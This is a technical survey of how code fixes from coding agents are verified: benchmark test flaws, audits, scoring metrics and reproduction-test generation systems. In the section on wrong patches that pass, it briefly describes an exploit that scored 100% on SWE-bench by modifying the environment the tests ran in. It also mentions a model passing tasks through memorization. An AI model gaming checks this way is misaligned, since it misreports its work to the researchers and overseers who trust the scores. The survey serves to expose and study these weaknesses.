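# Judging code fixes when a repository's own tests are inadequate: generated reproduction tests, learned scorers and hybrid verifiers

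## Why can a repository's own tests fail to judge a fix?

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading a software project's files, running commands and editing code. People usually give it an issue, a written report of a bug or a missing feature, and it returns a candidate patch, a proposed change to the code. Deciding whether the patch resolves the issue requires a verifier, which is anything that takes a patch and returns a verdict or a score on its correctness. The standard verifier is the project's own test suite, a set of short programs in the same repository that each run part of the code and check the result.

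Many repositories have no suitable tests, or have tests that accept wrong fixes, reject correct ones, or do not run. Researchers have therefore built substitutes: tests that a language model writes from the issue, trained models that score a patch without running it, and hybrids of the two.

### One issue, from report to verdict

A user of SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and included the few lines of code that caused the crash and the error message. SymPy's developers merged a fix. A merged fix like this is called the reference patch, or the gold patch in some papers. In the same pull request (a set of changes submitted to a project for review), the developers added a test that checks whether `kernS` turns this input into the expression 2x/(x−1).

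OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this case as an example of a sound task. The case comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of resolved issues from 12 open-source Python repositories, each paired with the pull request that resolved it. The agent receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and never sees the tests. The benchmark's software then applies the agent's patch and runs two groups of tests. Regression tests, which pass both before and after the reference fix, check that old behaviour still works. Fail-to-pass tests, like the new assertion about `kernS`, fail on the old code and pass once the reference patch is applied. A patch counts as correct only if every test in both groups passes.

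Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues (2026) formalize the second condition in *MULTI-SWT-BENCH*. Let R be the old codebase, X the patch that resolves the issue, and R∘X the codebase after that patch. A test t is fail-to-pass if exec(t, R) = F and exec(t, R∘X) = P, where F and P mean fail and pass.

The fail-to-pass test provides the main evidence that a patch fixes the bug. A patch that changes nothing passes every regression test, since the old code already did. But the assertion about `kernS` entered the repository together with the fix, so nobody could have used it to judge a candidate on the day of the report. Open bugs usually lack such a test, because if a working test had covered the behaviour, the suite would already have been failing. As Kusama and colleagues point out, a patch can pass all existing tests without fixing the reported problem.

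### Wrong patches that pass

A test added for the issue may still check too little to judge a fix. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a method for strengthening benchmark tests, distinguishes two weaknesses. Tests have a coverage gap when they never run some of the code that the patch affects, and a semantic blind spot when they run that code but accept behaviour that is only superficially right.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit on the forum LessWrong, gives a clear example from SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark with longer tasks. The task was to let users of the forum software NodeBB register with an invitation token and no email address. Both tests still supply an email address during registration, so neither checks the requested behaviour. The auditor guesses that the benchmark collected any commit that modified a test, and that here the developers had only adapted old tests to a changed function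 signature. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less common programming languages, describes a similar defect in one of its own tasks. The original tests covered only five of the error types that the change had to handle, so they accepted an incomplete patch.

Estimates of how often wrong patches pass the tests vary with what the researchers counted. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier manual studies. In one, 12.75% of 251 patches from a single agent were wrong but passed. In the other, an average of 7.8% of the passing patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified were wrong. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by task, in which 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had tests that accepted wrong patches, even though people had screened those tasks.

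The highest figure, almost 20%, comes from SWE-ABS. Its strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, according to the review of the evidence in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). This figure is less certain than the others because it depends on the new tests being right. Before the main evaluation, the SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 in which a new test was tied to particular behaviour of the reference patch. The team revised or removed those tests. A separate manual study classified only 100 of the rejected patches.

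Carefully written tests judge fixes better, but they can still accept incomplete ones. Zhang and colleagues examined DeepSWE, a benchmark with hand-written checks designed to pass any working implementation, and judged these the strongest official checks in their audit. They removed one block of changes at a time from each reference patch, making the patch incomplete by construction. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete patches still received full marks. They also cite an exploit that solved no task but scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. It worked because the tests ran inside an environment that the patch could modify, and the scoring software accepted the output without verifying it.

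### Correct patches that fail

The *SWE-ABS* paper treats passing the developers' tests as necessary but not sufficient for a patch to be correct. There is good evidence that passing proves little, but passing isn't strictly necessary either, because a correct patch can fail those tests.

One SWE-bench issue reports that a function in the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignores its `copy` argument. An agent could reasonably make the argument work, but the hidden test requires a deprecation warning with an exact wording, including the version numbers in which the change takes effect. The developers settled on that wording in the pull request discussion, which the agent cannot read. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two more cases. In pylint, a code checker, the tests import a function named `get_annotation` that the issue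 never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem without defining a function by that name fails with an import error. In SymPy, a pull request fixed three separate issues with the function `nthroot_mod`, and the tests check all three even though the task describes only one.

Sometimes the tests contradict the task. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that in one task from the OpenLibrary project, the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two. The LessWrong audit found a test for the software flipt that preserved a bug by requiring the result "false" for a check of whether 3 is absent from a list that does not contain 3.

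OpenAI has audited these benchmarks three times. For the 2024 audit, 93 software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three developers labeling each task. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for underspecified issue texts, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% overall. These shares lean high by design, because OpenAI used the most severe of the three labels for each task. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from those that remained. GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. Easier tasks could explain part of that increase, but OpenAI found that scores also rose within each difficulty level, which is consistent with the old tests having rejected correct patches.

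The screening missed many flawed tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, of 138 Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of them. The tests enforced unstated implementation details in 35.5% of the tasks and checked functionality that the description left out in 18.8%. The remaining flawed tasks had assorted problems. Because the audit covered only tasks that o3 struggled with, the 59.4% rate does not extend to the whole benchmark. But the audit found about 82 flawed tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed, even though three people had approved each one.

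OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's July 2026 audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, began with an automatic filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents that could run the tests and read the repository examined each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. They labelled 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers also independently reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews labelled 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

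The two reviews differed most on lenient tests. The engineers named low coverage as the main defect in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. The filter relied partly on traces of failed attempts, which are unlikely to reveal tests that accept incorrect fixes. The LessWrong auditor, who drew 100 tasks at random, found leniency common. The true share of defective tasks may well be above 30%.

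These flaws also make a pass harder to interpret. The best model had passed 80.3% of the public tasks, so if about 30% are broken, it passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests explain some of those passes, and memorization probably explains some of the rest. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 Verified tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests depend on a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue does not require, and the model's reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from a later release.

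Repairs to the benchmarks are under way, and Scale AI issued a second version of SWE-bench Pro in September 2026. But Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its latest finding without the label for each task, so outsiders cannot drop the bad tasks and recompute a score. Repair is also risky because a stricter test that rejects more wrong patches can easily reject correct ones too, as the 53 faulty additions in SWE-ABS show.

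### Repositories that will not build

Tests also can't judge a fix if they don't run properly. They need an environment with the right language version, libraries and often a particular operating system, which engineers usually save as a Docker image, a packaged snapshot of a machine. If the environment is broken, every patch fails, including the correct ones. Environments sometimes fail even on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on Epoch AI's machines, typically because a test needs network access or the stated dependencies conflict.

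Ordinary repositories are harder to set up. *SetupX* (2026), a system of language-model agents that set up repositories, sorts the failures into incompatible dependencies, missing toolchains, incomplete package installation and a mismatched way of checking the result. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) reports that SetupX reached a 92% pass rate on 100 Python repositories, against 73% for Anthropic's agent Claude Code. Such rates depend heavily on how the setup is checked. In the same paper, 90% of repositories passed a static search for missing imports, but only 38% passed when the imports were executed.

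Better agents will raise these numbers up to a point. *RAT* (2026), another setup system, describes cases that reasoning cannot solve, where dependencies have disappeared from the internet or the code needs private services, credentials or proprietary data. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds that many private, enterprise and legacy codebases have no reproducible environment or no comprehensive test suite.

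### What a verdict is for, and what the verifier may see

Developers of coding agents use a verifier's verdicts in three ways. First, when an agent has written several patches for one issue, the verifier chooses which to submit. Second, developers filter training examples by keeping the trajectories (full records of an agent's attempts) whose patches the verifier approves, and train a model to imitate them. Third, they use the verdict as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many issues and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. A wrong verdict affects only one issue when the verifier is choosing a patch, but in reinforcement learning it affects how the model behaves afterwards. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) observes that accepting wrong patches reinforces incorrect behaviour and rejecting right ones penalises correct behaviour. How much damage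 this does in practice has to be measured in training experiments.

Verifiers also differ in the information they receive. Some have only the issue and the code. In *Veritas*, for example, an agent writes the checks without access to a reference patch or the candidates it will judge. *Dockerless*, a model that reads through the repository before scoring a patch, receives the issue, the candidate and the reference patch. The reference makes its task easier, so its accuracy should not be compared directly with that of a verifier that lacks one.

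Whether a reference fix exists depends on where the issue comes from. A merged commit in a project's history provides one, which can then be used to check any new test. The Qwen Team's pipeline, for example, keeps a test only if it fails on the old code and passes after the merged fix. Even tests written by developers do not always meet this kind of requirement. Kusama and colleagues lost 169 of 2,132 tasks when they required a clean fail-to-pass result and excluded outcomes they could not evaluate reliably.

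An open issue has no reference fix yet, so a generated test can only be checked for failing on the old code. It may fail because of an unrelated error, such as a misspelled import, and would then keep failing even after a perfect fix. Training on past commits allows a fuller check, because the test can also be run on the reference fix to see whether it passes. Even then, the check only shows that the test accepts one correct solution. It may still reject another, as the tests for `get_annotation` do.

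### How to measure a verifier

False acceptance means passing a wrong patch, and false rejection means failing a correct one. Suppose 40 of 100 patches are correct and 60 are wrong, and a test passes 36 of the correct ones and 9 of the wrong ones. It falsely rejects 4 of 40, or 10%, and falsely accepts 9 of 60, or 15%. Of the 45 patches that pass, 9 are wrong, or 20%. Published figures use different denominators (the 7.8% above is a share of passing patches), and the share of passing patches that are wrong depends on the agent as well as the test. If only 10 of the 100 patches were correct, the same error rates would let through 9 correct patches and 13 or 14 wrong ones, so about 60% of passing patches would be wrong.

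Tests pass or fail a patch, while trained models give it a score. These scores are usually evaluated by AUC, the chance that a random correct patch scores higher than a random wrong one. If two correct patches score 0.9 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the correct patch scores higher in three of the four pairings of a correct patch with a wrong one. The AUC is therefore 75%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

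AUC depends only on how the scorer ranks patches, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. Calibration measures how closely the scores match the fraction of patches that are correct. If 50 patches score about 0.8 and 40 of them are correct, the scorer is well calibrated at that level; if only 25 are correct, it is overconfident. Calibration matters for accepting patches above a fixed score, or for submitting nothing when no candidate looks good enough.

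Best@K measures the first use above directly. It is the share of issues resolved when the verifier picks one of K candidate patches. Suppose an agent writes four patches for each of ten issues, and seven of the issues have at least one correct patch. If the verifier picks a correct patch for five issues, Best@4 is 50%. No verifier could exceed 70%, and if half the patches are correct for each of those seven issues, picking at random would give 35% on average. A Best@K figure means little without both the maximum and the random-choice baseline, because a strong agent can raise it even when the verifier picks no better than chance.

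Computing any of these measures requires knowing which patches are correct, and nearly all published work determines this by running trusted tests. Zeng and colleagues trained *Dockerless* on examples whose final verdict matched the test outcome, and evaluated it on 776 samples from two benchmarks that have working tests. A scorer trained this way also learns the tests' mistakes. Label errors limit measured accuracy too, so if 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect verifier will appear to be right 90% of the time.

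Zhang and colleagues checked their labels more thoroughly than most. They kept a SWE-bench Verified task only if its official tests accepted the reference patch, rejected an empty patch, and gave the same verdicts in three runs. Where they could construct a reference patch with one line missing, the tests had to reject that too. Of 140 tasks, 138 qualified. They concede that this shows only that the tests can separate these patches, which are simpler than a real agent's attempts. Where the official tests are still too lenient, a generated test that correctly rejects a patch they accept is counted as wrong. A model that saw a benchmark's fixes in training may also recognise a correct patch from memory without being able to judge one.

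The larger difficulty is that generated tests and learned scorers are meant for repositories without usable tests, and those repositories can't supply trusted verdicts to check them against. Engineers could read the patches instead, but the reviews described above needed five or six people per task. The published accuracy figures come from well-tested, mostly public projects, many of them in Python. They don't measure how much harder it may be to judge fixes in a private codebase with twenty years of undocumented conventions.

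## How does a language model write a test that reproduces an issue?

When a repository has no test for an issue, a language model can try to write one from the issue text and the current code. This reproduction test should fail because of the reported problem and pass after a correct fix. For example, a user of a Java mathematics library reported that some `equals` methods return true when both arguments are NaN, the special value for an undefined number, which contradicts the IEEE standard. A good reproduction test asserts that comparing NaN with NaN returns false. Some coding agents already write such tests as they work. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) describes how the minimal agent mini-SWE-agent first tries to write a reproduction test, then edits the code and reruns the test to check the edit.

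A test that reproduces an issue has to fail because of the bug described in the issue, which is harder than getting it to fail at all. *AssertFlip* (Khatib, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) lists many other reasons a test can fail, including syntax errors, wrong imports, missing setup, calls to functions that don't exist, and placeholders such as `assert False`.

The test must also pass on a fix that does not exist yet, so the model has to infer from the issue what the new code should do. Suppose it wrongly inferred that comparing two NaNs should raise an exception. Its test would fail on the old code, apparently for the right reason, but it would also fail on every correct fix.

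*Large Language Models are Few-shot Testers* (Kang, Yoon and Yoo, 2022) introduced Libro, a system that generates many tests and ranks them. Libro asked OpenAI's model Codex for 50 tests per Java bug report, put each test in the existing test class with the most similar vocabulary, and added missing imports. It produced at least one test that compiled and failed on the old code for 570 of 750 bugs, but only 251 bugs had such a test that also passed after the developers' fix.

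Libro uses agreement among the tests to guess which failures reproduce the reported bug. It groups failing tests by error type and message, and shows nothing if the largest group is too small. It then favours groups whose failure matches behaviour mentioned in the report, followed by larger groups and shorter tests. When Libro required at least two tests to agree, it reproduced 63% of the bugs for which it showed results. Requiring at least eleven raised that share to 84%, but discarded more than half of the bugs it had reproduced. Agreement is weak evidence when all the tests come from one prompt, since they can all repeat the same misreading of the issue.

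### Drafting a test and repairing it

Later systems run each test and use the result to correct it. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026) describe one such system, IBM's e-Otter++, in *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection*. e-Otter++ takes the issue and the old code and returns a single test.

An earlier IBM system, *Otter* (2025), writes the first draft. Otter uses a language model to find the files, existing tests and functions relevant to the issue. The model then plans what to read and which tests to write or modify, revises the plan after checks, and writes the test. Rule-based code fixes any imports the model invented, and a linter looks for errors without running the test.

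Finding the right existing tests seems to matter more than finding the faulty code. With GPT-4o, the repaired tests succeeded for 42.6% of issues when the system had located the right tests and 24.2% when it had not. Whether it had located the faulty code made less difference, with success rates of 37.8% when it had and 34.2% when it had not. Existing tests give the model setup code and conventions to copy, but issues whose tests are easy to find may also be easier in general.

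e-Otter++ runs the draft on the old code and gives the output to a critic, a separate call to the language model. The critic reads the issue and the output and decides whether the test failed for the right reason. If it approves, the loop stops. If not, it points out the line that probably caused the error, quotes the most relevant part of the issue, and names any functions worth reading. The system looks up those functions, and the model rewrites the test. The loop runs for at most ten rounds.

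An issue from the astronomy library Astropy shows how quoting the issue text can help. GPT-4o wrote `ascii.write()` in its test, but the correct call, which appeared in the issue text, was `tbl.write()`. The wrong call is more common, so a model is likely to produce it.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the system on TDD-Bench Verified, which has 449 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Repair raised the number of successful (fail-to-pass) tests from 141 to 167 with GPT-4o and from 145 to 179 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

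They then removed parts of the repair loop one at a time, using GPT-4o. Removing the faulty line, the quotation or the function lookup reduced successes from 167 to between 152 and 154. Setting the temperature (the randomness of the model's output) to zero during repair gave 155. Removing the critic had the largest effect, leaving 132. Later rounds depend on the critic, so this version repaired each test only once, and the comparison also reflects fewer attempts. But the unrepaired drafts had 141 successes, so a single unguided repair made the tests worse overall, probably because it spoiled some drafts that were already right. Much of the critic's value may come from preventing such repairs.

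The critic makes many mistakes. When Ahmed and colleagues gave it 449 tests written by the developers, it rejected 128, even though all of them reproduce the issue. On Otter's drafts, it approved 127 of the 141 successful tests and 49 of the 308 unsuccessful ones, so more than a quarter of the drafts it approved were unsuccessful. It is given only the issue and the test's failure on the old code, so it can easily approve a test that fails in a plausible way but checks for the wrong result from the fix.

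The number of repair rounds also helps predict whether a test will succeed. Most tests either needed no repair or used all ten rounds, and fewer than 2% of those that used all ten succeeded. e-Otter++ keeps these tests as candidates and relies on a later selection step, though a system could reasonably discard them.

### Ten versions of the prompt

A single draft of a test often doesn't reproduce the issue, so most systems write several. They usually raise the temperature to make the drafts differ, but each draft still starts from the same prompt, including any misleading information in it. e-Otter++ varies the prompt to produce ten drafts and repairs each one separately.

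Five of the prompts keep the original issue and vary the supporting context. One uses Otter's full planning process. The other four skip the plan and show the model all the code Otter located, only the tests, only the code that probably needs fixing, or none of it.

The other five prompts use rewritten versions of the issue:

- A standard version has headings for the problem, the steps to reproduce it, and the expected and actual behaviour. Only 28% of the original issues already followed this format.
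- A simple version removes jargon specific to the project.
- A version without code drops the issue's snippets.
- A version with a test adds the model's first attempt at a reproduction test.
- A version with a patch adds the model's first attempt at a fix.

The SymPy issue sympy-23413 shows why dropping the code can help. The report included a snippet that manipulates a matrix with NumPy, a library for numerical arrays. SymPy does not depend on NumPy, and the issue's test environment does not include it. Given the original issue, the model wrote a test that also used NumPy. The test cannot run there, so it fails on the old code and would fail on any fix. The repair loop may struggle to correct this because each repair prompt includes the original issue with its NumPy snippet. Dropping the snippet helps the model avoid using NumPy, which the developers' own test does not use either.

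Removing code snippets from issues would be a poor default. With GPT-4o, drafts from issues without their snippets succeeded on 77 of the 449 issues, compared with 141 for the original text. Snippets often contain the exact call that triggers the bug. Rewritten issues are still useful because drafts from them sometimes succeed where drafts from the original fail, even if they do worse on average.

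With all ten prompts, at least one repaired test succeeded for 260 issues with GPT-4o and 322 with Claude, compared with 219 and 260 for the five prompts based on the original issue. Ten drafts have an advantage over five simply because there are more of them, so Ahmed and colleagues also compared the varied prompts with the same number of drafts at higher temperatures, and the varied prompts did better. Removing any one prompt lost only between 1 and 12 issues. Removing the version without code lost 7 with GPT-4o and 4 with Claude.

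The extra information in a rewritten issue might come from the model's memory of the developers' test. Four experienced programmers examined 50 cases in which rewriting had turned a failed test into a successful one, and only one case led at least two of them to suspect memorization. The programmers could catch a memorized line in the rewritten issue, but not everything the model might remember while writing the test. Stronger evidence against memorization comes from 267 issues created in 2025, after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training data ended. Repair still raised successes on these issues from 65 to 86, and at least one of the ten tests succeeded for 158 issues.

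Changing the issue text may also help other systems. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (2026) examines two open-source test generators and reports a significant improvement from adding information to the issue description.

### Choosing a test without the real fix

e-Otter++ now has ten tests and must return one. Ideally it would run them all on the fixed code, but there is none, so it uses patches that a language model has generated. They come from Agentless, an open-source program that writes 40 candidate patches per issue. e-Otter++ takes the five most frequent ones, after normalizing the patches so that trivial differences don't count, and runs every test on the old code and on each of the five patched versions.

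The selection follows fixed rules and doesn't involve a language model:

1. Keep the tests that fail on the old code and pass on at least one patch. If there are none, keep all ten and go straight to step 3.
2. Sort the remaining tests by how they failed on the old code. Prefer failed assertions, then other failures in which the test ran, then errors that stopped the test from running properly. Keep only the best group that contains any tests.
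3. Choose the test with the highest coverage of the patches' changes.

A patch's coverage is the fraction of its deleted and added lines that the test runs. The system averages this over the five patches.

Good evidence supports the order in the second step. Among the repaired GPT-4o tests, about half of those with failed assertions succeeded, compared with 9% of those that stopped with an error. The table shows how many of the 449 issues had a successful test at each stage.

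| Test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---:|---:|
| First draft from the original issue | 141 | 145 |
| The same draft after repair | 167 | 179 |
| Random choice, no patch filter | 162 | 201 |
| Highest coverage, no patch filter | 182 | 213 |
| Random choice after the patch filter | 227 | 278 |
| Highest coverage after the patch filter | 231 | 283 |
| At least one success among the ten tests | 260 | 322 |

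The patch filter helps far more than coverage. With Claude, the filter raises the result from 213 to 283 issues when coverage breaks ties, while adding coverage to the filter gains only about five. The table's random choices also do better than picking any of the ten tests at random, which would succeed on about 136 issues with GPT-4o and 161 with Claude. This is probably because the table's choices are made after the tests are sorted by type of failure. If so, the sorting alone adds roughly 25 to 40 issues.

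Imperfect patches can still expose many bad tests. A test that imports a missing library fails on all five patches, whether or not any of them fixes the bug. But the filter can also discard a good test. If all five patches are wrong, a good test will fail on all of them, and the filter will select a worse test that passes on one. A patch may also pass a test because the same model misread the issue in the same way when writing both.

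The system chose a successful test for 88% of the issues where Claude had written at least one. Among the 267 newer issues, Claude had written a successful test for 158, and the system chose a successful one for 114 of those (72%). Weaker patches may explain part of the drop, since the patches for the newer issues came from various systems on a public leaderboard and resolved fewer than 40% of issues on average.

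Generating patches also costs money. Ahmed and colleagues estimate $2.75 per issue with Claude, of which $1.70 is for the tests. They note that a coding agent would often generate patches anyway, which would spread the cost. However, they suggest generating the patches used to select tests with a different system from the one that wrote the patch under review, to reduce the risk of shared errors.

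*Echo* (Fei, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a generated patch to improve one test instead of choosing among ten. The system first turns the repository into a graph that links directories, files, pieces of code and documentation. A model searches this graph for code related to the issue and for three existing tests to imitate, and refines its search if the results look insufficient. A separate repair program writes one candidate patch. The model then writes a test from a prompt containing the issue, the retrieved code, the example tests and the candidate patch.

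Echo must also work out how to run the test. Many other generators rely on being given the right command, which is available on a benchmark but often not in an ordinary repository. In Echo, a model infers the command from the project's files and runs the test, and another call to the model compares the failure with the issue. If they don't match, the test writer receives the failure log and revises the test. Once they match, a rule-based check runs the test on the old code, where it should fail, and on the patched code, where it should pass. If either result is wrong, the log goes back to the test writer, with at most two retries.

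On SWT-Bench Verified, a set of 433 issues that also comes from SWE-bench Verified, the final check and its retries increased the number of successes from 256 to 287, gaining 44 issues and losing 13. But only 205 of the 278 tests that passed the check on the first attempt were correct when run on the reference patch.

A failed check can be misleading too. In one Django issue, the test command stopped working after Echo applied the patch because the working directory had changed. Fei and colleagues found that in such cases the model often relied on the earlier failure on the old code and kept its test almost unchanged. This saved some correct tests, but it also means that whether a failed check was ignored depended partly on the model.

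Fei and colleagues credit the code graph with much of Echo's success, because Echo did better than Otter++, the predecessor of e-Otter++, even without the final check. But Echo ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model than the GPT-4o used for the Otter++ result, and its prompt included a candidate patch, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the graph contributed.

### Writing a passing test first

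AssertFlip, a system by Khatib and colleagues, has the model write a test that asserts the buggy behaviour and passes on the old code, then reverse the assertion. Starting from a passing test avoids many failures unrelated to the bug. In one Astropy issue, adding a structured array to a table wrongly converted the array to a type called `NdarrayMixin`. The first version of the test asserts that this conversion happens, and passes. The reversed version asserts the correct behaviour, so it fails until someone fixes the bug.

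Starting from a passing test helps because software can check whether a test passes, whereas judging why a test failed requires interpretation. A passing test has no missing imports or broken setup, so if the model then reverses only the assertion, a failure probably comes from that assertion. If the first version doesn't pass, the model gets up to ten rounds to correct it using the error messages. After reversing the assertion, AssertFlip calls the model again to check whether the failure matches the issue. If it doesn't, AssertFlip starts again with a new plan, up to ten times.

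AssertFlip returned a test for 326 of the 433 issues in SWT-Bench Verified, and 189 of these tests succeeded. When Khatib and colleagues kept the other stages but asked GPT-4o for a failing test directly, it returned 330 tests, of which 105 succeeded. This was the largest effect in their experiments. Successes fell to 167 without the check on the failure, 181 without the planning stage, and 141 without any fresh starts. Giving AssertFlip the exact location of the developers' fix didn't change the total.

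Reversing an assertion is easiest when the buggy behaviour has an obvious opposite, as with the NaN comparison. If a function returns the wrong string, the model still has to infer the right one from the issue, and AssertFlip never runs the test on a candidate fix to check whether that answer is plausible. Of the 326 tests AssertFlip returned, 137 were unsuccessful.

*Issue2Test* (Nashid, Pradel and colleagues, 2025) also aims for a failing test from the start, but does more to analyze the issue and the failure. It prompts a model for several possible causes of the bug and writes a separate test prompt for each. It also prompts the model for advice on writing tests for that project. This step relies on what the model learned about the project in training, so it is less likely to work for a private codebase.

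Issue2Test then runs each test and classifies the outcome as a compilation error, a runtime error, a failed assertion or a pass. Each outcome leads to a different repair. For example, if the test passes, the model changes it so that the bug makes it fail. The loop runs for up to 20 rounds, and a model ranks the remaining tests.

Issue2Test describes a Django issue in which a method ignored choices that a child class had redefined. The first generated test could not run because its model class did not belong to an installed application. The system diagnosed the problem and added the missing label. On the next run the assertion failed because the method did not return the text for the new choice, and the system accepted the test.

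The model made the same kind of judgement incorrectly on an issue from Sphinx, a documentation generator. It decided that a failed assertion matched the issue, so the loop stopped, but the test also failed after the developers' fix. Nashid and colleagues found three Sphinx issues in which the assertion failed both before and after the fix. Running the test on a generated patch might have caught the mistake if the patch was good enough.

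Newer designs combine several of these ideas. *ReProAgent* (2026), for example, first locates the bug, traces its cause along the execution path, and examines existing tests to plan how the new test should fail. It then writes the test, runs it, and revises it.

### Training a model to write the tests

The systems above rely on elaborate prompting of commercial models. Companies that cannot send their code to an outside provider need a model they can run themselves, and Soni, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) trained several open models for this purpose in *SWE-Tester*. They used tests written by developers, whereas other researchers had already trained open models, such as R2E-Gym's testing agent, on attempts by commercial ones.

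They started with about 140,000 pairs of issues and pull requests. They kept those that changed exactly one test file and at most three source files, and removed the repositories used in their evaluation. This left 41,000 examples, of which 23,000 were short enough for training. They trained the model to produce the developers' changes to the test file from the issue, the old source files and the old test file. They did not verify that every change reproduces its issue, because many repositories had no working environment for running the tests.

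To write a test for a new issue, SWE-Tester first retrieves the source files that are probably faulty and four likely test files. The trained model writes eight candidate edits for each test file, 32 in total. The system discards edits that don't apply, that introduce errors such as a failed import, or that produce no failing test on the old code. Like Libro, it then looks for agreement among the remaining edits, scoring each by how many identical copies it has and how similar it is to its closest neighbours.

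Training improved all five models. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B went from reproducing 1.4% of the issues in SWT-Bench Verified to 11.8%. Part of this gain came from formatting, since the share of issues for which its edits could be applied rose from 31% to 85%. But formatting can't explain all of the improvement. For Gemma-3-12B, the share of issues for which edits could be applied rose only from 86% to 91%, while the share it reproduced rose from 0.9% to 8.1%.

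Success also kept rising as Soni and colleagues increased the number of candidates from 4 to 32, so a company could use more computing time to get better tests. The selection method may be limiting the system's success. Successful edits ran two to three times as much of the code changed by the real fix as unsuccessful ones did, and Soni and colleagues consider this coverage a better signal than agreement. Since the real fix is unavailable in practice, they suggest estimating it from generated patches, as e-Otter++ does.

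## How often does a generated test reproduce the issue?

Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, wrote tests that reproduced 65.3% of 340 issues in eight programming languages. It reproduced 82.5% of the Python issues but 52.5% of the C++ issues. Kusama and colleagues measured this on Multi-SWT-Bench, where the same agents do the same task in every language. Most other results cover Python alone, and the best are above 80%.

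### What counts as a success

*SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduced the scoring rule that Multi-SWT-Bench uses. It adapts SWE-bench so that an agent receives the issue and the old code and writes tests instead of a fix. The benchmark runs those tests on the old code and again with the reference patch applied. The agent succeeds on an issue if at least one test fails on the old code and passes with the patch, and no test fails with the patch.

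For the Java library whose `equals` methods wrongly treated two NaNs as equal, a test asserting that the comparison returns false is fail-to-pass. The agent may add a second test that two ordinary equal numbers still compare as equal. That test passes before and after the fix, so it doesn't count against the agent. But if the agent adds a third test that expects an exception, that test fails on the reference patch, and the agent gets no credit for the issue. This rule is strict, but it suits a verifier that requires a patch to pass every test, because a single bad test can cause that verifier to reject a correct patch.

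Mündler and colleagues also measure change coverage, the share of the reference patch's lines that the generated tests run. They count removed lines run in the old code and added lines run in the fixed code, and treat a modified line as one of each. They exclude lines that neither the project's existing tests nor the developers' new tests run, such as documentation. If the generated tests run *r* of the *R* removed lines and *a* of the *A* added lines, change coverage is (*r* + *a*)/(*R* + *A*). For example, a test that runs two of two removed lines and three of eight added lines has a change coverage of 50%.

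A test can succeed while running little of the fix, because one input that triggers the bug is enough. For example, one SymPy pull request fixed three separate issues with `nthroot_mod`. A test for any one of them would be fail-to-pass, even if it never ran the code for the other two. Running changed lines doesn't guarantee success, since Claude Opus 5's unsuccessful tests still ran 37% of them on average, compared with 59% for its successful tests.

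The main Python benchmarks differ slightly. SWT-Bench has 1,983 issues, after Mündler and colleagues dropped 311 whose reference patches did not reliably pass the developers' tests. Most researchers use SWT-Bench Verified or the smaller SWT-Bench Lite, which has 276 issues. SWT-Bench Verified is smaller than SWE-bench Verified because 67 issues had no developer test suitable for a fail-to-pass evaluation (*Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, 2026). According to *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026), SWT-Bench may run whole test files, whereas TDD-Bench Verified runs only the contributing tests, but systems generally perform similarly on both.

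### Results in eight languages

Multi-SWT-Bench contains 1,963 issues from 51 repositories. To save money, Kusama and colleagues ran their experiments on 340 of them. They tested 12 combinations of a model and an agent framework (the software that gives the model its tools and instructions), without internet access for the agents. The table shows the success rates of the three best combinations.

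| Language | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 in MOpenHands | GPT-6 Astra in Codex |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Python | 82.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Rust | 71.1% | 71.1% | 57.8% |
| C | 70.0% | 62.5% | 55.0% |
| TypeScript | 66.7% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| JavaScript | 66.7% | 53.3% | 57.8% |
| Go | 62.2% | 46.7% | 44.4% |
| C++ | 52.5% | 42.5% | 45.0% |
| Java | 50.0% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| All | 65.3% | 57.9% | 56.5% |

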